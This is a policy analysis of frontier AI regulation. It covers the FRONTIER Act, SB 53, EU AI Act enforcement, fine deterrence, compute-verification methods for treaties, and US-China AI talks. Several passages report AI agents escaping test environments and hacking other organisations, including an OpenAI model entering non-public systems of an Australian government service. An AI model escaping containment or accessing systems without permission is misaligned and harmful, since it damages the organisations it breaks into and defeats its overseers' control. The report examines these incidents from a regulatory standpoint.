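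The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, depends on a new Under Secretary of Commerce, who would have 180 days to write rules on frameworks, the licensing of IVOs and what counts as a major change to a model. The June draft would have given CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The FRONTIER Act has no such provision, and its fees cover only the cost of registering developers. The duty to hire an IVO begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client. If the office never licensed one, the duty would never begin, so the administration could block it without repealing any of the law. This is plausible, given that the White House opposed any new federal body with power to regulate AI broadly, according to Lennett's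 *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (2026).

Utah legislators are already debating a conflict of interest in private auditing, which is that a company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. The FRONTIER Act forbids the company and the auditor to hold a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the result. However, the auditor still has a reason to please a client who can hire someone else next year. Having the government assign auditors would remove much of that pressure. Legislators also have to define what an audit measures before anyone can do one well, a more basic difficulty that Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, raised at the panel Keith covered.

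SB 53's record should become easier to judge in January 2027, when annual reports on incidents and employees' disclosures are due. The state will combine the figures and remove names. Low figures would still be hard to interpret, because they could mean either that little went wrong or that companies and employees reported little.

### The first European cases

The EU will probably provide the first major test of enforcement. The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Both companies have disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests for information and is studying the replies.

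In the current case, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital technology, convened the EU's scientific panel on AI on 9 October. Acting on the panel's advice, the Commission's AI Office then sent its questions, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Replies arrived on 24 November. The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European companies, and how the developers have since changed their risk assessments, KultureGeek reports. About five months will have passed between OpenAI's disclosure in July and the start of formal proceedings, and any fine would come later. Five months is respectable for a regulator whose powers began only in August, but developers can release several new models in that time.

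The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. Some lawyers argue that the act doesn't apply to a model that is still being tested. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the act applies once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. People familiar with the case gave Bloomberg a different argument, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

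Under the official's reading, a developer would be liable only after an escape that reached Europe, while the wider reading would require it to control the risks of its internal research before anything escaped. Article 55 gives the wider reading some support because it covers risks from a model's development. If the lawyers are right, though, the most heavily enforced AI law would not cover the stage at which loss of control is most likely to begin. SB 53 explicitly covers internal use, but its fines are far smaller.

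### When a fine deters

A fine, like a penalty for breaking a pledge, needs an expected value greater than the gain from a breach. If *p* is the chance that a breach leads to a fine, *F* is the fine and *G* is the gain, the condition is

*p* × *F* > *G*.

For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $1.5 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million, or about ten minutes of revenue. A large developer can be fined under SB 53 if it fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework, and the size of the fine depends on how serious the violation is (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

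Suppose, with invented figures, that skipping safety tests lets the company release a model 30 days early and that each of those days is worth $10 million in profit, for a total gain of $300 million. The table assumes that the regulator treats the episode as one violation and imposes the maximum penalty.

| Law | Maximum fine | Largest gain it deters if *p* is 10% | Chance needed to deter a gain of $300 million |
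|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $100,000 | No chance is high enough |
| RAISE Act or SB 315, repeat violation | $3 million | $300,000 | No chance is high enough |
| FRONTIER Act, violation lasting 100 days | $100 million | $10 million | No chance is high enough |
| FRONTIER Act, 100 days of defying an emergency order | $1 billion | $100 million | 30% |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | $150 million | 20% |

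A 20% chance of a fine is harder to reach than it looks, because a fine depends on several steps. If half of all breaches are discovered, the regulator pursues half of those, and it wins four cases in five, then *p* is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 20%. Audits and protection for employees who report problems raise the share of breaches discovered, while a larger legal staff raises the shares pursued and won.

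Even if the state caught every breach of SB 53, the company in the example would come out $299 million ahead after paying the fine, so the law's deterrent has to come from the other consequences of a breach becoming public. If the company would also lose $2 billion in business, a 15% chance of exposure would be enough to deter it. SB 53 makes exposure more likely by requiring companies to state what they do, forbidding false statements and protecting employees who reveal them. The threat of exposure works best on a company whose customers care about safety. The EU can also restrict a model's access to its market, which for some companies would be worse than any fine.

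These calculations all assume the gain is ordinary profit. A company that expected the next model to decide the race might value winning at more than any fine a court would impose. An order to stop, with prison for those who defy it, would then be a more credible deterrent than a larger fine. This is a good reason for researchers to care more about the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers than about its daily penalties.

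### Whether the laws will last

Opponents of state AI laws have so far failed to override them by statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. President Trump then issued Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, directing the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules could implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power, Broadband Breakfast reports.

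An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can make the law harder to keep, and sometimes that pressure is enough to lead a state to back down. While lawsuits from Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were still undecided, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a law based mainly on giving notice. In Utah, a White House letter may have been enough to stop Doug Fiefia's bill, which would have required safety plans and incident reports from large developers. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia, a Republican, then unseated a state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, so defying the White House doesn't seem to have hurt him with his party's voters.

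When Illinois passed its frontier law in July 2026, the law firm Wilson Sonsini knew of no federal challenge to California's or New York's, but thought Illinois's was more exposed because it requires audits. There are too few cases to prove a rule, but they suggest that the more a law requires of companies, the more opposition it faces and the less likely it is to last. A modest law can still be the basis for a stronger one. Illinois copied most of the text of California's SB 53 and restored the independent audits that California's legislators had dropped.

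### After the midterms

By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in January 2027. That is too few to override a presidential veto without Republican votes, because an override takes two-thirds of each house. If everyone voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. If the Senate keeps its rule that most bills need 60 votes to end debate, even a bill the president supports would need four Republican senators.

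The president is less likely to sign a bill with floor preemption, which lets states keep stricter laws. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard that would override state laws. Trahan's revision would leave the strictest of those laws in place, and Obernolte hadn't agreed to it by the end of November. The likely compromise is that Democrats accept fuller preemption in return for federal audits and incident reports. They have less reason to accept that now that they control both houses of Congress, and they have more to lose because they also govern more states.

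Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists other proposals that will compete for attention. One would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency exists, and another would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, has won a seat in the House and wants federal rules with independent verification. The law firm expects bipartisan support to create openings for legislation but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. None of the three speakers at the panel Keith covered was confident that Congress would enact a comprehensive AI law within 12 months.

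Public opinion favours government action on AI, but polls show little about what kind. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Much of that concern may have been about electricity bills and land, since voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres.

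It is sensible to plan on new state laws in 2027 and, at most, narrow federal ones. Congress can attach a narrow provision to a bill it has to pass. Leaders of both parties in the House support adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, and a clause on incident reporting could be added the same way. In the states, Democrats took full control of six more governments and won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Attorneys general bring the lawsuits under all three frontier laws, so state elections affect enforcement as well as legislation. Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification. In Utah, Fiefia will be a senator when he tries again to pass his bill.

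### The case against regulation, and the replies

Critics say that AI rules go out of date before they apply. This is a fair criticism of the 10^26 threshold, which measures computing power rather than danger. As algorithms improve, models below the threshold may become dangerous, while cheaper chips bring harmless models above it. California has asked its Department of Technology to recommend new definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature has to adopt them. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them, so harmless models can be exempted, but covering dangerous ones below the threshold would take a new act of Congress. Letting the Under Secretary "adjust" the thresholds would fix this. The laws are less rigid than critics suggest, because most of the technical detail is in the companies' frameworks, which they must review every year. However,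 this means that companies write many of their own rules.

Capture is a more serious worry. A regulated industry can shape a law to suit itself or to burden smaller rivals. Concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, an advocacy group called Secure AI and the agency that would administer the law led to amendments to the Illinois bill. Those amendments clarified who may audit and how auditors must protect company secrets, Rewind 93.5 reports. Legislators also moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens. The clarifications make audits more workable, but the later date and the bar on lawsuits mainly help the companies. The thresholds exempt nearly all start-ups, so the charge that big developers want these laws in order to crush start-ups is less well supported. Capture is more likely to produce a law so mild that the leading companies hardly have to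 change what they do, which measuring the law's depth would reveal.

Industry groups also object to the cost of complying with different rules in different states. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, not just the three frontier laws. Those three share most of their definitions and duties, so a developer can write one framework for all of them. Schruers's warning that small firms may withdraw from some states is more plausible for laws on age checks or chatbots, which, unlike the frontier laws, apply to small firms.

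The last objection is that strict rules will drive development abroad. Moving wouldn't free a company from these laws unless it also gave up its customers. The RAISE Act applies to models that developers build, deploy or operate even partly in New York, and the EU's rules apply to models on the European market wherever their developers are based. A frontier developer also needs enormous numbers of chips, and most of them are in the United States. A company is more likely to release a model late in Europe, or to keep its best systems for internal use, than to leave. A stronger version of the objection is that Chinese developers could catch up while American ones comply. That would matter if a law forced American companies to hold back for longer than their lead of about seven months, but publishing a framework, paying for an annual audit and reporting an incident within three days take very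 little of that time.

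## What states can agree on and check

No American or European law reaches a Chinese developer that trains a model in China and uses it there. Only an agreement between governments deals with this directly. How much it achieves depends on what the governments will accept and on verification, which is how each checks that the other is keeping the agreement.

### From alerts to a halt

The table orders the possible agreements by depth, starting with the one that asks least of the states that join.

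| Agreement | What each state must be able to check | How it could check | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | That the other side passes on the serious incidents it knows of | Comparing alerts with company disclosures, press reports and intelligence | Usable now, but would miss well-kept secrets |
| Shared testing practice | That the other side uses the methods it describes | Joint exercises on the same model | Usable now |
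| Bans on particular uses | That nobody has built or switched on the banned use | Intelligence, and computer records after an event | Weak, with no good method in sight |
| Common safety standards | That every frontier model passed the agreed tests, and that the model in use is the one that passed | Inspectors, whistleblowers, secure records of which model ran on which chips | People could start soon; the technical part needs years of research |
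| Limits on training | That no training run exceeds the limit, on known or hidden chips | Chip records, inspection, satellites, monitoring of computing use | Good for finding large sites, immature for checking what they do |
| A halt | That chips are off or do only permitted work, and that banned research has stopped | All of the above, with the chips gathered at monitored sites | Good for switching off known sites, poor for small sites and for research |

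An agreement that requires more of governments can be easier to check. A ban on letting AI launch military strikes requires little of a government, but it is close to unverifiable, because an army could remove the human step by changing some software, and satellites could not detect the change. A halt requires far more, but one part of it is easy to confirm, which is that a data centre has been switched off. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that a data centre's operator can cut the power to every chip from a single point. It is much harder to check that a site that stays on is doing only permitted work.

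Verification also can't show that a rule is a good one. Even if inspectors were certain that a model scored below the agreed limit on a test of biological knowledge, the test might miss what makes the model dangerous.

### Finding the chips

If the United States and China agreed that nobody may use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, each government would need to know where the other country's AI chips are, whether those chips did the work their owners declared, and whether they did any undeclared work.

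Chip records are the natural place to start because so few firms can make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A registry could therefore track each new chip from the factory to a data centre. Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

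Satellites can find large sites without anyone's permission. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually has an array of cooling towers that looks odd for such a small building. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. One automated classifier of satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. These results assume that nobody is hiding anything. If a state is hiding its data centres, Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out a secret site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

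Whether a site of that size matters depends on the limit. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and large training runs use perhaps 40% of that. A run of *C* operations on *n* chips therefore takes about *C*/(*n* × 4 × 10^14) seconds.

| Limit on training | 1,000 hidden H100s reach it in | 10,000 in | 100,000 in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 operations | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
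| 10^26 operations | 8 years | 10 months | 29 days |
| 10^27 operations | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for an agreement, four of which set a ceiling on the computation used in training. The ceilings run from 10^24 operations, in a draft treaty from MIRI, to 10^27. With today's methods, inspectors would have a good chance of finding a site powerful enough to break the highest ceiling within a year, but little chance of finding one powerful enough to break the lowest within a month. Detection will get harder as algorithms improve, because the ceiling will have to be lowered to keep covering the same capability.

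### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to find out what the chips are doing without learning the owner's secrets. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software has identified AI training from data on power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy. Those tests took place in data centres where nobody was trying to fool the software, and nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who disguises training as something else.

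A stronger method is to re-run part of the training. The developer gives inspectors a sealed record of the training run, and they repeat randomly chosen segments on a small computer cluster that both governments have secured. If 5% of the segments are false and the inspectors repeat 60 of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. The cluster outputs only whether the results match, so the model stays confidential.

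Re-running the declared work can't reveal work that the developer left out, so inspectors also have to account for all the computation the chips could have done. At 40% efficiency, 100,000 H100s can perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If the developer declares only 2 × 10^26, the missing 1.1 × 10^26 is enough for an illegal training run. Power meters can show whether the chips were busy, but inspectors still have to estimate their efficiency. If that estimate is wrong by a tenth, they could overlook 3 × 10^25 operations or accuse an honest developer of hiding them.

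*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, combines these ideas with older ones. It describes six "layers", each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. The layers cover only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of chips running for months.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
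| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a protected log of its own activity | Each side must trust the chip's maker; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chip |
| Sensors and re-running | Power meters and similar devices give a total to set against the declared work | Nobody yet knows how to catch code and data designed to pass the re-run |
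| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through a narrow, protected channel | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | Third parties can't easily confirm the findings |

The methods that rely on people need little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect a determined state to get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. He cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If that work began in January 2027, the meters would be in place between mid-2032 and early 2035. The automated coder will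 probably arrive before then, according to Halstead's forecast. An agreement that has to come before the automated coder would therefore need inspectors, informants and devices that technicians can add to existing chips.

Several mediocre ways of detecting violations can still be useful together. Suppose, with invented figures, that whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each have a 30% chance of exposing a violation. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. They aren't fully independent, since a state that frightens its whistleblowers will also coach the staff whom inspectors interview, so the combined chance would be lower. But a state deciding whether to cheat must weigh what it would lose if caught, and inspectors need only detect the violation early enough for the other side to respond. Ansari argues for the same standard in hardware,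 where a monitoring device doesn't have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence.

Some verification can start without a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that the United States test verification on the chips it already sells abroad, for example through a live video tour in which a remote auditor tells staff where to point the camera. The rules that a halt would add are much less developed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers limits on research itself, such as a cap on AI-generated training data, which inspectors might enforce by running AI-text detectors over the data. The paper concedes that an agreement might struggle even to define which improvements in data are forbidden.

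### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Their agreements on AI belong in the top three rows of the first table.

After the Washington visit, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House promised another exchange by November in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports nearly the same terms. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

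Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the talks for the United States. On 10 November, he said he wanted the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. China's public summary of the dialogue listed neither topic.

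Six days later, and three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips. The interim rule increases scrutiny of exports to several countries and restricts Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium and other minerals to the United States was also due to expire later that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

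Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes warm gestures and unresolved disputes. The most specific result on AI is the understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions. Bessent described it in a television interview the next day, which Reuters reported in an article carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). According to Xinhua's more general account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The new understanding is broader than the one Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which was that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

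A planner should treat the reported agreement between the US and Chinese leaders on "minimum guardrails" for AI as one leader's description of a conversation. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) traces the phrase to Trump's interview with NBC, in which he added that the leaders hadn't discussed a definition. He spoke of "joint guardrails" the next day and told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. The Chinese readout, as The Straits Times summarises it, promises only greater cooperation on AI.

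The incident channel is the most useful of these results, but it is still mostly undefined. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements don't specify who will staff it, which incidents count or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. A mistake like that could follow an incident such as the one in June 2026, when an OpenAI model in an internal exercise got into non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes health statistics. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's system instead, officials in Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether an American company had lost control of it or an American agency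 had sent it.

A short definition could cover any case in which a model gets into a computer system in the other country without permission, whether or not it does harm, with a first notice required within 24 hours. SB 53's narrower definition would be a poor model. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A published text on staffing or thresholds would be the best early sign that the channel is real.

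The chip controls also help verification by keeping many of the most advanced chips in countries where American officials can trace them. But they encourage China to make its own, and a registry based on TSMC's output won't include chips from Chinese factories unless Beijing opens those factories to inspectors. Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy because it was building its own supply, which he thought was many years behind. If he is right about the gap, a registry of the existing supply chain will be useful for some years.

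### Wider bodies

Far more countries have joined AI agreements that require little of them. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics has the support of 193 countries and the OECD's has 46 adherents, but neither is legally binding. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy would be legally binding. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Union and 18 countries had signed it by March 2026, but none had ratified it. Ratification would do little to reduce the harms considered here, because the convention sets no technical requirements for frontier models.

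The United Nations has mainly produced reports and resolutions. Its advisory body on AI counted hundreds of guides and principles worldwide and found no global framework to coordinate them. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that only a few states participate actively and continuously in the most important initiatives. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue. These can help governments agree on facts but can't bind them.

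China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan. Some observers saw it as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with AI supply chains, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Neither group is likely to produce a rule that binds both China and the United States as long as each group has the support of only one of them.

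### Depth against participation

The contrast between UNESCO's 193 countries and the two in Shenzhen fits a pattern the economist Scott Barrett describes in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). No world government can force a state to join a treaty or stay in it, so the treaty has to be in each member's interest. A state that stays out still benefits from the members' restraint. The members could threaten to abandon that restraint if a state leaves, but doing so would hurt them too, so the threat is hard to believe. Negotiators therefore often have to choose between a demanding treaty with few members and an easy one with many.

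Suppose, with invented figures, that ten equally important countries would each accept a different amount of restraint, from 1 unit for the least willing to 10 for the most. A treaty that requires 2 units from each member would attract nine countries and produce 18 units in total. One that requires 5 would attract six countries and produce 30, and one that requires 9 would attract two and produce 18. The middle treaty produces the most restraint in this example, and insisting on either full membership or the highest standard would give up much of the restraint that was possible.

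Frontier AI differs from this example because two countries matter far more than the rest, so an agreement between them could set demanding requirements without needing many members. That advantage will shrink as cheaper training lets more countries develop AI with dangerous capabilities. Barrett's remedy for poor participation is to penalize countries that stay out. The Montreal Protocol did this by restricting trade with non-members in the chemicals it controlled, and the proposal to deny advanced chips to states without certified AI regulation would work the same way.

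Shallow treaties can also look more successful than they are. States comply with most of their treaties, and some scholars have concluded from this that enforcement matters little. Abram and Antonia Chayes, in *The New Sovereignty* (1995), blamed most breaches on vague wording or states' lack of means to comply, which clearer texts and practical help can fix. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. When a treaty requires more, states gain more by cheating, so larger penalties are needed to deter them.

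Both sides have a point about AI. An incident channel that never defines "incident" will fail in the way Chayes and Chayes describe. The understanding on military decisions supports the reply to them. Neither army wants a machine to start a war that nobody ordered, so perfect compliance would be almost no evidence of whether the two governments could limit training, where each would gain a great deal by cheating.

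### Whether treaties achieve their aims

The broadest evidence comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), which collected 224 studies of treaties' effects and pooled the results of the 82 that met a higher standard of quality. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not.

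Hoffman and colleagues also asked which features of a treaty's design made a difference. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement showed potential to improve results. Treaties that worked seemed to do so more through the social pressure and changing norms around an agreement than through slow legal processes.

These findings should lower expectations of an AI treaty without penalties, but they don't show what one with penalties would achieve. States choose which treaties to join and which to enforce, so an enforced treaty may do well partly because its members already supported its aims. Human rights treaties also cover how a government treats its own citizens, so other members have little reason to punish violations. An agreement on AI training would protect members from each other, and each could respond to a violation by resuming its own training. Trade agreements work similarly, because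 members can withdraw benefits from one that cheats. That is encouraging, but nobody has tested whether the comparison holds for AI.

### Whether to start early

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that researchers should stop designing comprehensive agreements in advance. The United States can regulate most frontier developers alone and sees little it needs from others. The United States and China increasingly guard their models as strategic assets, so they won't want inspectors near them, and smaller countries lack the leverage and expertise to press them. Governments also keep changing their minds about what AI is for, so negotiators who spend two years on a deal about misinformation may find that their leaders now care about weapons. Leicht gives the example of the EU's AI Act, which began as a technical product safety law and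 nearly failed once heads of government took an interest.

Leicht expects states to reach agreements in reaction to events, as Britain and the United States did in 1922 when they stopped a naval arms race whose costs had become intolerable. He expects the agreements to be narrow and leaders to settle them in a hurry, so he wants researchers to have short, separable proposals ready for officials to use in many possible crises.

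The talks of 2026 mostly support him. AI was one item in a trade negotiation, and the results were narrow and came after a summer of alarming incidents. But the governments set up a dialogue and a channel before any AI disaster had killed anyone, which suggests that leaders will sometimes act on a warning. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press before the September summit that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible but wasn't necessary. She thought it would be enough for Trump and Xi to acknowledge that AI endangers both countries.

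David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, objects that China has already rejected slowing down and that AI differs from Cold War nuclear weapons because "we don't have trust and we can't verify". His first claim goes beyond the public evidence. Beijing attacked Amodei's call for pacing, but Amodei's essay also proposed keeping advanced chips from China, which no Chinese government would welcome. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, said in the same week that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI. This does not show that Beijing would accept a limit on training, and state-linked media have suggested that Washington should first apply safety rules to its own companies.

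His second claim is partly right. Nobody can now verify a ban on a military use, a limit on research or a very low ceiling on training. A ceiling of 10^27 operations would be easier to verify, because a site that could break it within a year would need around 80,000 H100s and as much power as a small town. Verification of nuclear weapons also began with gaps. The 1963 test ban left out underground tests but was still worth having. Negotiators on AI can likewise start with limits they can verify and leave the rest for later.

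Leicht's advice to prepare for a crisis is also a reason to start verification research early. Officials can adopt a two-page text overnight, but trusted clusters, vetted network taps and trained inspectors take longer to produce. His favourite example, the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, relied on inspectors from the IAEA, which had existed since 1957. If an AI crisis came in 2029, leaders would have no such agency to rely on, so they might settle for a vague promise.

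Agreements are still worth working on because some harms cross borders whatever a single country does. If a Chinese developer releases a model that helps people make a pathogen, the United States can't recall it by law. China has the same problem with American models, which gives it a motive to talk. This shared risk is a reason to draft incident thresholds and test inspection methods on exported chips. The United States could use the inspection methods to catch smugglers even if it never signs anything with China. The risk doesn't justify drafting the charter of a world AI agency, a field in which researchers had already mapped 47 proposals by 2023.

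## How one level helps or blocks another

Estimating the value of work at one level requires some idea of how it affects the others. A company's pledge can become the text of a law, or it can lead legislators to think they don't need one. A law can make a treaty credible, and fear of a foreign rival can stop the law from passing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a campaign for voluntary audits is worth 10 units by itself and that a law requiring audits would be worth 100. If the campaign raises the chance of the law by five percentage points, it is worth 15 units. If it lowers that chance by 15 points, it is worth −5, which is worse than doing nothing.

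### From promise to statute

Safety frameworks went from voluntary commitments to legal requirements in a little over two years, between Anthropic's first policy and SB 53. In June 2026 OpenAI asked Congress to legislate too. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes OpenAI's plan as a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law.

A company commitment is an easy way to test a rule before it becomes law. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, warns that a fixed list of safety requirements is likely to put 95% of a company's compliance effort into things that matter little, while some of the largest risks aren't on the list. He says Anthropic has seen this happen several times with its own policy. The 95% is an impression rather than a measurement, but he is right that a company can correct a bad requirement in weeks, while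 a legislature may need years.

Codifying a company's commitments can also weaken them, because once the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, the company has a reason to put less in it. thezvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. This may be innocent, since a legal filing needs different wording from a working policy. But if the commitments in the two documents diverge, California will be enforcing the less demanding ones. A statute that sets minimum contents for the framework would limit how much companies could leave out.

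The wording of a weak pledge can end up in law too. The White House accord of September 2026 includes the line "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. *Incumbent Advantage*, an article in the newsletter AI Central, objects that six companies would then have written the rules for everyone else, and that the accord is weaker than what any of them had publicly demanded. Anyone helping to draft a pledge should therefore consider whether they would accept the same wording in a statute.

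### When a promise replaces a law

John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett set out the opposite possibility in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, people who want a regulation have to pay to organise and lobby for it. Companies know this, so they can restrain themselves just enough that lobbying is no longer worth the cost.

A simplified version shows how much restraint that takes. Let *L* be the benefit to the public of the law, *s* the benefit of what companies do voluntarily, *k* the cost of a campaign and *q* its chance of success. If the campaign fails, the public still has *s*. Campaigning is worthwhile when *q*(*L* − *s*) is greater than *k*, so companies can prevent it by offering at least

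*s* = *L* − *k*/*q*.

With invented values of 10 for *L*, 4 for *k* and 50% for *q*, companies can prevent a law worth 10 by offering voluntary measures worth 2. If a researcher has already drafted the bill and gathered the evidence, the campaign costs only 2 and the companies have to offer 6. Her work triples the value of the voluntary measures, even if nobody introduces the bill.

Maxwell and his colleagues used American data on toxic chemicals to test whether the threat of regulation leads companies to cut pollution voluntarily. They measured the threat by membership of conservation groups, and found that companies cut their releases more where it was greater. They also showed that, under certain conditions, such self-regulation leaves both companies and the public better off because nobody has to pay for a political fight. That conclusion is harder to apply to AI, because a company can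 rewrite a safety policy once campaigners stop pressing for regulation, while a factory has less reason to remove cleaner equipment it has already installed.

The model assumes that people calculate how the pledge compares with the law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz, 2019) tested how people actually respond, using experiments on three groups that press for environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. Participants considered a polluting industry, and the researchers varied what its companies had already agreed to do about the pollution. Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government regulation, especially when every company in the industry took part.

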